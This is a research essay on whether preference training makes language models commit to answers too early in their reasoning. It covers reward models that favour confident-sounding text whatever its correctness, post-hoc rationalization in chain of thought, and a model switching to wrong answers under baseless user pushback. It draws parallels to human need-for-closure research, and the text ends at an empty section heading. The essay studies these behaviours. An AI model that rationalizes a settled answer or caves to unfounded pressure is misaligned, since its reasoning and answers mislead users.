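# Does preference training make language models commit too early when they reason?

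## The claim and what it would take to test it

Preference training, a stage in building most of today's chat models, adjusts a language model toward answers that people, or models used in their place, rate as better. Many of these chat models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before giving a final answer. If raters like answers that sound sure, preference training could teach a model to settle on an answer in the first lines of its reasoning and revise it too rarely afterwards.

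Suppose a shop cuts the price of a £100 coat by 20%, then raises the reduced price by 20%, and someone asks a model what the coat costs now. The model first writes that the two changes cancel out, so the price is £100 again. It then calculates that 20% off leaves £80 and that putting the 20% back adds £20, which makes £100. The right answer is £96, because 20% of £80 is only £16. Calculating the increase correctly would have revealed the mistake, but the model made the calculation fit the answer it already had. Reasoning that justifies an answer already settled is called *post-hoc rationalization*.

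The example doesn't show what caused the behavior. Attributing it to preference training requires some idea of what that training does and what comes before and after it.

### The stages of training

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with similar questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, so that it answers questions instead of adding more of them.

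Preference training works on comparisons. Its raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first fit a *reward model* to many such pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, R. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. The reward model itself learns by lowering this loss on each pair:

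loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the prediction or the loss. The formula does not include correctness, so if the chosen responses in a dataset tend to sound more confident than the rejected ones, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring confident-sounding text higher, whether or not that text is right.

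*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces R with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which measures how much more likely response y is under the model than under a reference copy (normally the SFT model), scaled by a constant β. So if the pairs favor confident text, the model can learn that preference directly from them.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning, usually called RLVR ("reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"), bases the reward on a final answer that a program can check. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. On maths problems, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The name RLVR doesn't fit the whole stage exactly, because the stage also includes chat prompts for which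 another language model grades the response between 0 and 1. That grading is much closer to preference training than to checking a maths answer.

Preference labels also no longer have to come from humans. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data behind these methods, describes a shift toward using language models to judge preference pairs. For the 200,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3's reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many. They labeled the pairs without comparing the responses, on the assumption that the bigger model does better. For the version that answers without a long chain of thought, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues,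 2026) reports 125,000 pairs of that kind and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those of 23 open models.

This complicates the claim, because a human preference for confidence can enter such data only indirectly. It might enter through a judge model trained on people's ratings, or because the large model happens to write more confidently than the small one.

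### Wording, probability and commitment

Calling the coat answer "confident" could mean three things. The model may word it confidently ("clearly, £100"), which is called *expressed confidence*. It may put a high probability on £100, so that sampling repeatedly from that point would nearly always give £100. Or it may have committed to £100. *Commitment* is the point in the reasoning after which the answer no longer changes. Researchers look for it with *forced early answering*, in which they stop the reasoning at later and later points and make the model answer immediately each time. The results give a *confidence trajectory*, which shows how strongly the model favours an answer at successive points.

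A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to the probability it assigns to its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model put on its answer. The average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Instruction-tuned models stated higher confidence than base models, and their *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right, was worse, with an average gap of 0.287 against 0.191 for base models. "Instruction-tuned" covers both SFT and any training that came after it, so this evidence alone can't show that preference training caused the difference.

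A model's wording is no better a guide to when it has committed to an answer, because it can write "wait, let me check" after the answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the step at which a model's answer becomes stable. On average, this step came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. After it, the models kept hedging and rechecking, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed.

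Probability is also an unreliable measure of commitment, because a model can drop an answer it gave high probability or stick with one it gave low probability. The models that Scalena and colleagues studied often made guesses that they dropped before settling on an answer. For one model on maths problems, those guesses had an average likelihood of 0.69. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) reports the opposite case, in questions about pictures. Among one vision model's wrong answers, the wrong option led the right one by only 0.285 to 0.266 a quarter of the way through the reasoning, but it kept the lead to the end.

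Whether such a thin lead counts as commitment depends on the definition. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest one. For yes-or-no questions, the paper calculates δ, the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", at every point before the answer appears. Commitment time is the first point at which three conditions hold: the leading answer is the one the model eventually gives, the size of δ is at least 2 (so the leading answer has at least 88% of the two answers' combined probability), and that answer stays ahead from then on. The thin lead in the picture questions would be too small to meet the second condition. Under this definition a model can commit to a wrong answer, as happened in eight runs of one arithmetic task.

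Asking the model to rate its own confidence does not solve any of these problems. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers that a model could reach only through a hint or a faulty checker, and tried to distinguish them from properly reasoned ones by how early confidence rose. On maths problems, the model's own numerical ratings scored 0.763, 0.406 and 0.475 at this task in three settings, where guessing gives 0.5. A measure of the concentration of the model's answer probabilities scored at least 0.78 in all three.

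### Early and premature

Commitment is *premature* only at a point where further open reasoning, meaning reasoning that could still change the answer, would have raised the model's chance of being right. A model can settle on the answer to 12 times 12 before it writes a word without committing prematurely. The coat answer was premature, because working out 20% of £80 would have led to £96. If another thousand words would leave the model's chances unchanged, settling early is not premature, even if the answer is wrong. A right answer can still be premature if the model settled on it with a 60% chance of being right when further reasoning would have raised that chance to 90%.

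A confidence trajectory can show that a model committed early, but showing that it committed too early requires comparing its answer with the one it would have given if it had committed later.

Published work uses "premature" more broadly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make models answer at eleven points from 0% to 100% of the reasoning and record how often each answer agrees with the final one. They call confidence premature when agreement is already high at the start, whether the final answer is right or wrong, so the multiplication would count. They have reason to worry about such cases, because on commonsense questions that the models got right, 12.5% of the chains with early confidence contained a logical flaw, against 3.7% of those where confidence built up gradually. But on an easy question, the written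 reasoning can contain a flaw without reducing the chance of a right answer.

Pan and colleagues come closer, because they look only at mistakes. They call commitment premature when the wrong option leads by the midpoint of the reasoning and stays ahead, which happened in 33.8% of one model's errors. But their data do not show that more reasoning would have corrected those answers. Their remedy shifts the model's attention back to the picture and does not change the reasoning.

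Medicine has a related term, "premature closure", which means committing before enough *information* is available. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time on one question set. This is a real failing, but the remedy is to ask for more information or decline to answer, because longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact.

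### Four links

The claim about preference training is a chain of four links:

1. Feedback favours confident answers.
2. Training passes this preference on to the confidence a model expresses.
3. The effect reaches the reasoning and brings commitment forward.
4. Revision weakens, so that the model keeps answers it ought to drop.

The link about feedback is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can hold an answer fixed and change only how sure it sounds. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. Researchers can make the same comparison with human raters, and experiments on people's dislike of uncertainty may explain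 the results. None of this shows that a language model learns a preference for confident answers from the feedback.

A natural way to test whether preference training affects expressed confidence is to compare the same model before and after it. Leng and colleagues compared two such pairs, one trained with RLHF and one with DPO. The SFT versions spread their stated confidence over the scale, while the versions with preference training clustered near the top. This comparison doesn't show which feature of the training caused the difference, and changing the reward gives better evidence of that. They retrained a reward model to favour high stated confidence only on good responses. On a set of school maths problems, the language model trained with it was better calibrated by 6.44 points than one trained in the ordinary way.

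Evidence about wording doesn't establish when a model commits to an answer, since the two can easily differ. Testing whether preference training changes when a model commits requires forced early answering on *checkpoints*, saved copies of a model from successive stages of its training. Theory can help us judge whether the feedback could plausibly affect the reasoning. The route is more direct in some models than in others. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, both responses in each pair include the chain of thought, so DPO acts on the reasoning text itself. Where the pairs contain only finished answers, the effect would have to spread from the answer to the reasoning that precedes it.

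A test of revision should give the model a good reason to change its answer. Counting changed answers is not enough, because a model may change its answer when a user complains without evidence and still ignore a contradiction in its own working. Blank and colleagues took factual questions that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 answered correctly and had a user object with only lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. By that count, preference training appeared to make the model less committed to its answers. The direction of the effect also depended on the preference pairs. When Blank and colleagues trained on just the pairs from the two Qwen models, with the labels swapped so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

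Even a clear shift in commitment between two checkpoints would need careful interpretation, because pretraining, scale, SFT examples, RLVR or easy questions could also make a model commit early. Preference training could also cause earlier commitment for a reason unrelated to confidence, such as rewarding short answers. In that case, the claim's explanation would be wrong even though preference training was the cause.

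The cleanest test would be to train two copies of one SFT checkpoint on preference pairs matched for prompts, length and correctness. The chosen responses would sound more confident than the rejected ones in one copy's pairs, but not in the other's. Researchers would then force early answers from both copies on questions hard enough for reasoning to help, and afterwards make both reason further while free to change their answers. If the claim is right, the copy trained on confident-sounding answers will settle sooner and gain more from the extra reasoning. If it settles sooner but gains no more than the other copy, it is committing earlier but not more prematurely. If only its wording changes, the preference for confident-sounding answers has not affected its reasoning.

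## Early closure and time pressure in people

Psychologists have studied early commitment in people since at least the 1980s. In the experiments closest to the claim about preference training, they made definite opinions more attractive to participants and measured how much evidence participants looked at before forming one.

### Seizing and freezing

The main theory comes from the social psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster. Their 1996 paper, *Motivated closing of the mind*, defines the *need for closure* as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. Some people have more of it than others, and circumstances can raise or lower it in anyone. It shows up as urgency and permanence. Urgency, the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, makes people "seize" on early information, which corresponds to early commitment. Permanence, the inclination to keep that answer for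 as long as possible, makes them "freeze" on the resulting judgment and give later information little weight, which corresponds to weak revision.

Any firm answer satisfies the need for closure. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, distinguishes this need from the desire for a particular answer, such as good news from a medical test. A patient who wants good news stops looking when the news is good but keeps looking when it is bad. A patient who only wants the matter settled stops at the first plausible answer, good or bad.

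Kruglanski describes experiments by Webster that support this. Participants heard a woman give a speech against student exchange programmes and then judged what she really thought. People tend to assume that a speaker means what she says, even when they know she had no choice of side. Webster made the task seem dull to some participants by promising them a comedy video afterwards, and they made this mistake more often than participants who expected a lecture on statistics. In a later experiment, the task description drew attention to the pressure experimenters put on their subjects. Participants with the dull task were then the most likely to attribute a writer's essay to that pressure, provided her known views could have explained it equally well. The dull task had therefore strengthened whichever explanation came to mind first.

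### Time pressure and the fear of being wrong

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers. They varied the time pressure on participants and how much participants feared that their judgments would be evaluated and found wrong. Time pressure makes a quick answer more attractive, while the prospect of evaluation gives people more reason to avoid a wrong one. They therefore predicted that time pressure would strengthen primacy effects, ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring, and that fear of evaluation would weaken all three. They also expected time pressure to affect people who feared evaluation more than those who did not.

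A *primacy effect* occurs when early information about a person affects judgments of them more than equally relevant later information. For example, an employer who reads three good reports on a candidate and then three bad ones will often judge the candidate more favorably than if the bad reports had come first. Kruglanski reports that this effect grew under time pressure and shrank when participants had to justify their judgments.

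*Anchoring* means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. The anchoring experiment asked people to compare the chances of simple and compound events. If a draw succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that seven draws in a row all succeed is only 48% (0.9 to the seventh power), but people who start from 90% tend to stop too high. If each draw succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in seven draws is 52%, but people who start from 10% tend to stop too low. Time pressure generally made both errors larger, and accountability made them smaller.

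These results fit the theory, but time pressure is an awkward way to test it. A person in a hurry may neglect the later information because they have no time to weigh it, even if they have no desire for closure.

Two experiments that Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski published in 1987 avoid this problem. In one, participants tried to identify barely visible digits that a device flashed on a screen, and could repeat the flash as often as they liked. The experimenters told some participants that intelligence goes with the ability to form clear-cut opinions. They urged others to be accurate and promised them extra credit for getting nine digits out of ten. A control group heard neither message. The group told about clear-cut opinions looked the fewest times, the group urged to be accurate looked the most, and the control group came in between.

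The other experiment used photographs of everyday objects, such as a comb, from unusual angles. Participants listed as many guesses as they could and then chose one. The experimenters told one group that intelligence was linked to clear-cut opinions and another that it was linked to correct recognition, so the groups' instructions were more closely matched than before. The clear-cut group listed fewer guesses than the controls, and the correct-recognition group listed more.

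People with a raised need for closure were also more confident in their judgments, even though they had considered less. Kruglanski argues that they became confident because they had thought of fewer alternatives to begin with, so the one they chose had less competition. If that is right, high confidence can result from cutting a search short, and in those cases it isn't evidence that the search was good enough.

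These findings shouldn't be given much weight until other researchers confirm them. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985) confirmed the primacy result in three more experiments, and in some of them varied how much a mistaken judgment would harm the person being judged. Webster, Linda Richter and Kruglanski found stronger primacy effects in students who had just sat a final exam than in students tested around an ordinary class. The students tired from the exam also asked to see fewer pages about a job candidate before making up their minds. But Kruglanski co-authored every replication of the primacy result that he lists, and all of them predate the large preregistered replication projects that failed to reproduce many findings in social psychology.

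In later work, Sankaran, Szumowska and Kossowska (2017) argue that need for closure can either lower or raise effort. When people could reach an answer by an easy route or a demanding one, those with a high need for closure put in less effort, unless they thought the task important. So the link between wanting closure and thinking less seems to depend on whether a shallow answer is available and good enough for the purpose.

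### Answering to an audience

Research from outside Kruglanski's group also supports the finding that evaluation reduces primacy effects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 1983 that people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to all the evidence and revised their first impressions more readily. But his later work shows that this benefit depends on who the audience is and on whether people have already taken a position.

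Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously, while others expected to defend their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means a one-sided view and 3 means the writer recognises more than one side without connecting them.

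| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views made people think in more complex ways, but only if they had not yet taken a position. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, in which people who can't tell which objections will come try to prepare for several. Once people had taken a position, the same audience made their thoughts simpler, because they spent the time collecting reasons why they were right. Tetlock and colleagues had expected commitment alone to have some of this effect, but people who took a position anonymously went on to write thoughts that were about as complex as those of people who had taken none.

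People who knew their audience's views moved towards them if they wrote down their thoughts first, but not if they stated a position straight away. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, those who wrote first averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience, 4.37 for a conservative one and 4.80 when anonymous. People seem to have needed time to think before moving towards the audience's view, although Tetlock and colleagues had thought of this conformity as a mental shortcut.

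The gains in complexity were modest. Even the best group averaged 2.05, well short of a score of 3. The questions were political and had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the more complex thinkers were right more often.

In their 1999 review of the wider literature, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only special kinds of accountability make people more self-critical. Accountability helps most when people learn, before they form any opinion, that they will have to answer for a judgment to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the judgment. Few real audiences meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability "virtually always influences how people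 make decisions, but it's not always good."

An audience may also change only what people say. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers write in a National Academies chapter that, depending on its form, accountability can change the opinions intelligence analysts state in public or the way they think in private.

### When stopping early is a mistake

*Sequential sampling*, a family of mathematical models of decisions, provides a standard for how much thinking is enough, which these experiments do not provide. In these models, a person collects clues one at a time and stops when one answer leads by a set amount, called the threshold.

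Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each clue independently points to the right one 70% of the time. Someone who decides as soon as one answer is ahead by one clue will decide after the first clue and be right 70% of the time.

Someone who waits for a lead of two is in effect taking clues in pairs. Both clues in a pair point the right way with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both point the wrong way with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they cancel out and the count starts again from zero. The person therefore ends up with the right answer 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of the time. Since 58% of pairs settle the matter, this takes 2 / 0.58 = 3.4 clues on average. For a lead of any size k, the formula is:

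accuracy = 0.7^k / (0.7^k + 0.3^k)

A lead of three gives 92.7% accuracy and takes 6.4 clues on average. Raising the lead from one to two adds 14.5 percentage points of accuracy and takes about 2.4 more clues. Raising it from two to three adds only 8.2 points and takes about three more clues.

Which of these is best depends on the penalties for using clues and making mistakes. Suppose each clue carries a penalty of 1 and a mistake a penalty of 10. Stopping at a lead of one then has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, against 5.0 for a lead of two and 7.1 for a lead of three. The hasty person is wrong three times in ten but still has the best policy. If the penalty for a mistake is 50, the figures become 16, 11.2 and 10.1, and stopping after one clue is the worst of the three. The best threshold moves from one to two when the penalty for a mistake is about 17 times the penalty for a clue,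 and from two to three at about 36 times. More evidence would have made the hasty person more accurate in both cases, but stopping early was an error only when the penalty for a mistake was 50.

Seizing amounts to a low threshold in this model. Freezing is a separate fault. If two people both answer after the first clue and then see two more, the one who goes with the majority of the three clues is right 78.4% of the time, while the one who keeps the first answer regardless is right 70% of the time. Both committed equally early in the ordinary sense, but only the second lost accuracy, because the first was still willing to change.

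A little extra evidence may not improve accuracy. A second clue either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and a tie gives no reason to switch, so accuracy after two clues is still 70%. An experiment that gives people slightly longer to think could easily miss a premature commitment, because the extra time only changes the result if it brings enough evidence to overturn the first answer.

### Premature closure in medicine

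Doctors also use "premature closure" to mean failing to consider alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis, which is close to freezing. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, say that 75% of diagnostic errors are cognitive and that the most common causes are premature closure and the failure to consider alternatives.

In 2005 Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon published an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases, and premature closure was the single most common cause. Problems in the system around the doctor, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Many cases involved both, so the 74% includes cases in which the doctor's thinking was only part of the cause.

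The larger difficulty is that all 100 cases were errors. Doctors who sensibly wait for a lead of three clues would still be wrong 7.3% of the time, and a reviewer who studied only those cases would find, every time, a doctor who settled on a diagnosis before the decisive evidence came in. The reviewer would never see the other 92.7%, in which the doctors stopped at the same lead and were right. A neglected alternative is also much easier to spot when the reviewer already knows it was the correct diagnosis.

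Premature closure thus fairly describes many diagnostic errors, but a count of errors can't show that doctors in general stop too early. To show that, researchers would have to have some doctors consider the alternatives for longer on similar cases, then compare the gain in accuracy with the harm from the delay. The same problem arises with language models if researchers examine only their wrong answers.

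### What carries over to language models

Need for closure is a motive, but a language model can show the same behaviour without having that motive. If the chosen responses in its preference pairs settle on an answer early and seldom reconsider it, the model may learn to do the same. Seizing and freezing in a model would therefore not show that it has the human motive, and the lack of that motive does not make the behaviour less likely.

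Most of the things that trigger early closure in people don't apply to models either. A model does not get tired after an exam or impatient to watch a comedy video. A cap on the length of its reasoning somewhat resembles time pressure, but it also limits how much work the model can do. The time-pressure experiments in people are hard to interpret because of the same ambiguity.

The closest parallel is with experiments by Mayseless and Kruglanski, in which people checked less when they thought clear-cut opinions looked intelligent and more when they had a reason to be right. Preference labels that favour sure-sounding answers differ from rewards for a correct final answer in much the same way. The experiments make it more plausible that preference training leads models to commit too early, but they can't establish it. The participants understood what the experimenters valued and could change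 their approach at once. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and it could teach the model to sound definite without shortening its search.

Defensive reasoning is another case where similar behaviour may have different causes. After people took a position, their thoughts became simpler only if they expected to defend it to someone. A model may write one-sided reasoning after settling on an answer even without an audience, because text that agrees with what it has already written is the most likely continuation.

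The experimental designs transfer to models better than the explanations do. Researchers can give a model the same evidence in different orders and see whether its answer follows the early items, or they can reward one copy of a model for definite answers and another for correct ones. The arithmetic of sequential sampling also transfers, but it needs correcting because it assumes that the clues are independent, and the steps in a model's reasoning usually aren't. In the example of the £100 coat, a second calculation that again adds back 20% of the original price would give the same answer as the first but add no new evidence. Further reasoning of this kind can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

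The theory might also apply to the people who label preference pairs, since a rater who wants a firm answer may prefer the response that offers one. But the experiments measured how people reach their own judgments, not how they rate answers written by others, so applying the theory to raters would need separate evidence.

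## Do raters and reward models favour confident answers?

Someone who rates a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as someone taking advice. Both have to judge claims that sound more or less sure, often about something they don't know well. The most useful experiments on advice vary an adviser's confidence and accuracy separately.

### Confident advisers

In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each guess, participants saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could change their own. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either right every time or wrong every time.

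Participants learned the true weight after each of those photographs, and confidence then helped only the advisers who were right. Their credibility rating averaged 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were hesitant. When advisers were wrong, participants rated the confident ones as less credible than the hesitant ones, at 2.23 against 2.84.

A second experiment, with 377 people, included a group who never learned the true weights. On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate but only 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Another group could check the adviser's accuracy by giving up a lottery ticket each time. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser checked at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

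How easily raters can tell whether an answer is right depends on the task. A rater checking a sum finds out right away, but one comparing two explanations of an unfamiliar law has to look it up. That takes time, and a confident answer may make it seem unnecessary.

How an adviser expresses doubt also matters. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons report 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not penalise advisers for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying one event was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's summary, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, mentions one exception, which is that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". In later studies, Gaertig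 and Simmons (2023) found that people were usually more inclined to adopt an adviser's forecast if it came with a confidence interval.

People seem to object more to advisers who sound unsure of themselves than to information about uncertainty. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers even rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is very certain.

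### Human raters of model answers

Crowdworkers who rate language models seem to check confident answers less well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

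Raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They marked more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without an instruction to be assertive or cautious, although the researchers counted fewer. The cautious answers apparently had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this may be partly because good answers seem assertive. The cautious instruction also told models to write as if they didn't know the topic, which could have made the answers worse in other ways.

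In more recent data, the preference for confident answers is small. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two models. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the response in each pair that made more confident statements, then compared its picks with the human votes. Their measure multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the two responses differ in confidence, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

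Making more confident statements scored 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. If one response were more confident in every pair, 0.10 would mean that people voted for it 55% of the time. More structured formatting (0.17) and greater length (0.16) scored higher, and factual correctness, as judged by Gemini, scored 0.11. These scores are correlations, so the 0.10 may arise partly because confident responses were better.

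In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and so teach models to make things up confidently. The Arena votes lean that way, but only by 55–45, so those raters were far from consistent in rewarding confidence.

### Added certainty and hedging

"Favouring confidence" could mean liking expressions of certainty or disliking expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately.

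An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". Each reply consisted only of an opening, such as "I think it's", and named no city, so differences in score could only come from the wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86.

Under the formula that turns score gaps into predicted preferences, the gap of 2.68 between added certainty and hedging corresponds to a 94% chance that a judge prefers the certain version. The gap between plain wording and added certainty is larger, at 3.21, which corresponds to a 96% chance that a judge prefers the plain version. This reward model therefore scored both "I'm certain it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" well below plain wording.

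The preference data behind the reward model had the same ordering, though much more faintly. Zhou and colleagues searched four of its training datasets for both kinds of phrase:

| Phrase | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

When raters compared texts in different styles, they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with added certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with added certainty. So raters disfavoured hedging but did not favour added certainty. This comparison is weaker evidence than the reward model's scores, because the texts differed in content as well as wording. If writers hedge more when they know less, raters rejected some of the hedged texts because they were worse.

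Because raters penalise hedging rather than reward added certainty, preference training should push models towards plain statements, not towards words like "definitely", which readers might learn to discount. Readers take plain statements as confident too. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, people relied on an AI's plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain, but on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. The penalty also falls on words such as "maybe", which a model could use to keep another answer open.

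When prompts in the same paper asked models to say how certain they were, GPT-3 and Llama 2 models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the versions without RLHF did the reverse. The OpenAssistant reward model's scores may explain this, even though raters don't favour added certainty. A prompt that asks for a statement of certainty discourages a plain answer, so the model is left to express either certainty or doubt, and the OpenAssistant model scored certainty much higher. If OpenAI's and Meta's own reward models were similar, RLHF would have produced this pattern.

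In another version of the trivia game, people learned after each question whether the AI had been right. In the first 20 questions, the AI gave five wrong answers that sounded certain, but people still relied on 81% of its certain-sounding answers. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance because only 66% of those answers were right. But people gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one, so relying on every certain-sounding answer would have gained them about 0.32 points per answer on average. Their reliance therefore isn't good evidence that people ignore errors.

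### When the judge is a model

Many preference labels now come from language models, and some of these models react to hedging much more strongly than people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer had a plain version, a version with added certainty and a version with a hedge. The judges were given a reference answer and marked each version correct or incorrect.

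GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with added certainty and 73.7% with a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, the smallest judge whose size is public, hedging cut acceptance from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, however, accepted slightly more of the answers when they contained a hedge. Most of the judges favoured plain answers, then certain ones, then hedged ones, the same order as Zhou's reward model.

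Nine people did the same task on 100 of the questions. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on answers with added certainty and 87.0% on hedged answers. This fits the advice experiments, in which confidence mattered most when people could not tell who was right. The model judges also had the right answer, but often rejected a hedged answer that matched it.

Adding hedges to a model's answers can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one 58.6% of the time. With hedges added to the stronger model's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. The judges tested are now old, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to wording, so the effect may be smaller in preference data made today.

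### Attaching a confidence score

A model can also state its confidence as a number, and reward models tend to favour high numbers, as Leng and colleagues found. They added random scores to responses from RewardBench, a dataset of chosen and rejected answers, and tested ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which can score responses in the same way. There were four conditions:

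| Condition | What the reward model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen and rejected responses without scores | Usually scored the chosen one higher |
| Chosen with confidence | One chosen response with a high score and with a low score | Favoured the high score |
| Rejected with confidence | One rejected response with a high score and with a low score | Favoured the high score |
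| Confidence reversed | A chosen response with a low score and a rejected one with a high score | Favoured the rejected response much more often than without scores |

The test with rejected responses is the most revealing, because it is reasonable to favour high confidence in a good answer, but a bad answer should score better when it comes with low confidence. The reversed condition shows that the bias is strong enough to interfere with judgments of quality. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably learned to prefer confident wording and carried that preference over to the numbers.

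Leng and colleagues report that stated confidence rose after preference training, and that ordinary RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, made calibration worse. Their calibration results are more mixed than that. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error was lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons (six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning).

On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, for instance, calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 after PPO, while the share of wrong answers fell from 45% to 26%. A model that claimed almost complete certainty every time would have a calibration error close to its share of wrong answers. The SFT version therefore already seems to have been about as overconfident as it could be on these problems, and PPO improved its calibration by making it right more often. For Mistral 7B without step-by-step reasoning,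 calibration error rose on five of the six question sets, but by less than 0.02 each time. The evidence that reward models favour high stated confidence is stronger than the evidence that this preference worsened calibration.

### Newer reward models

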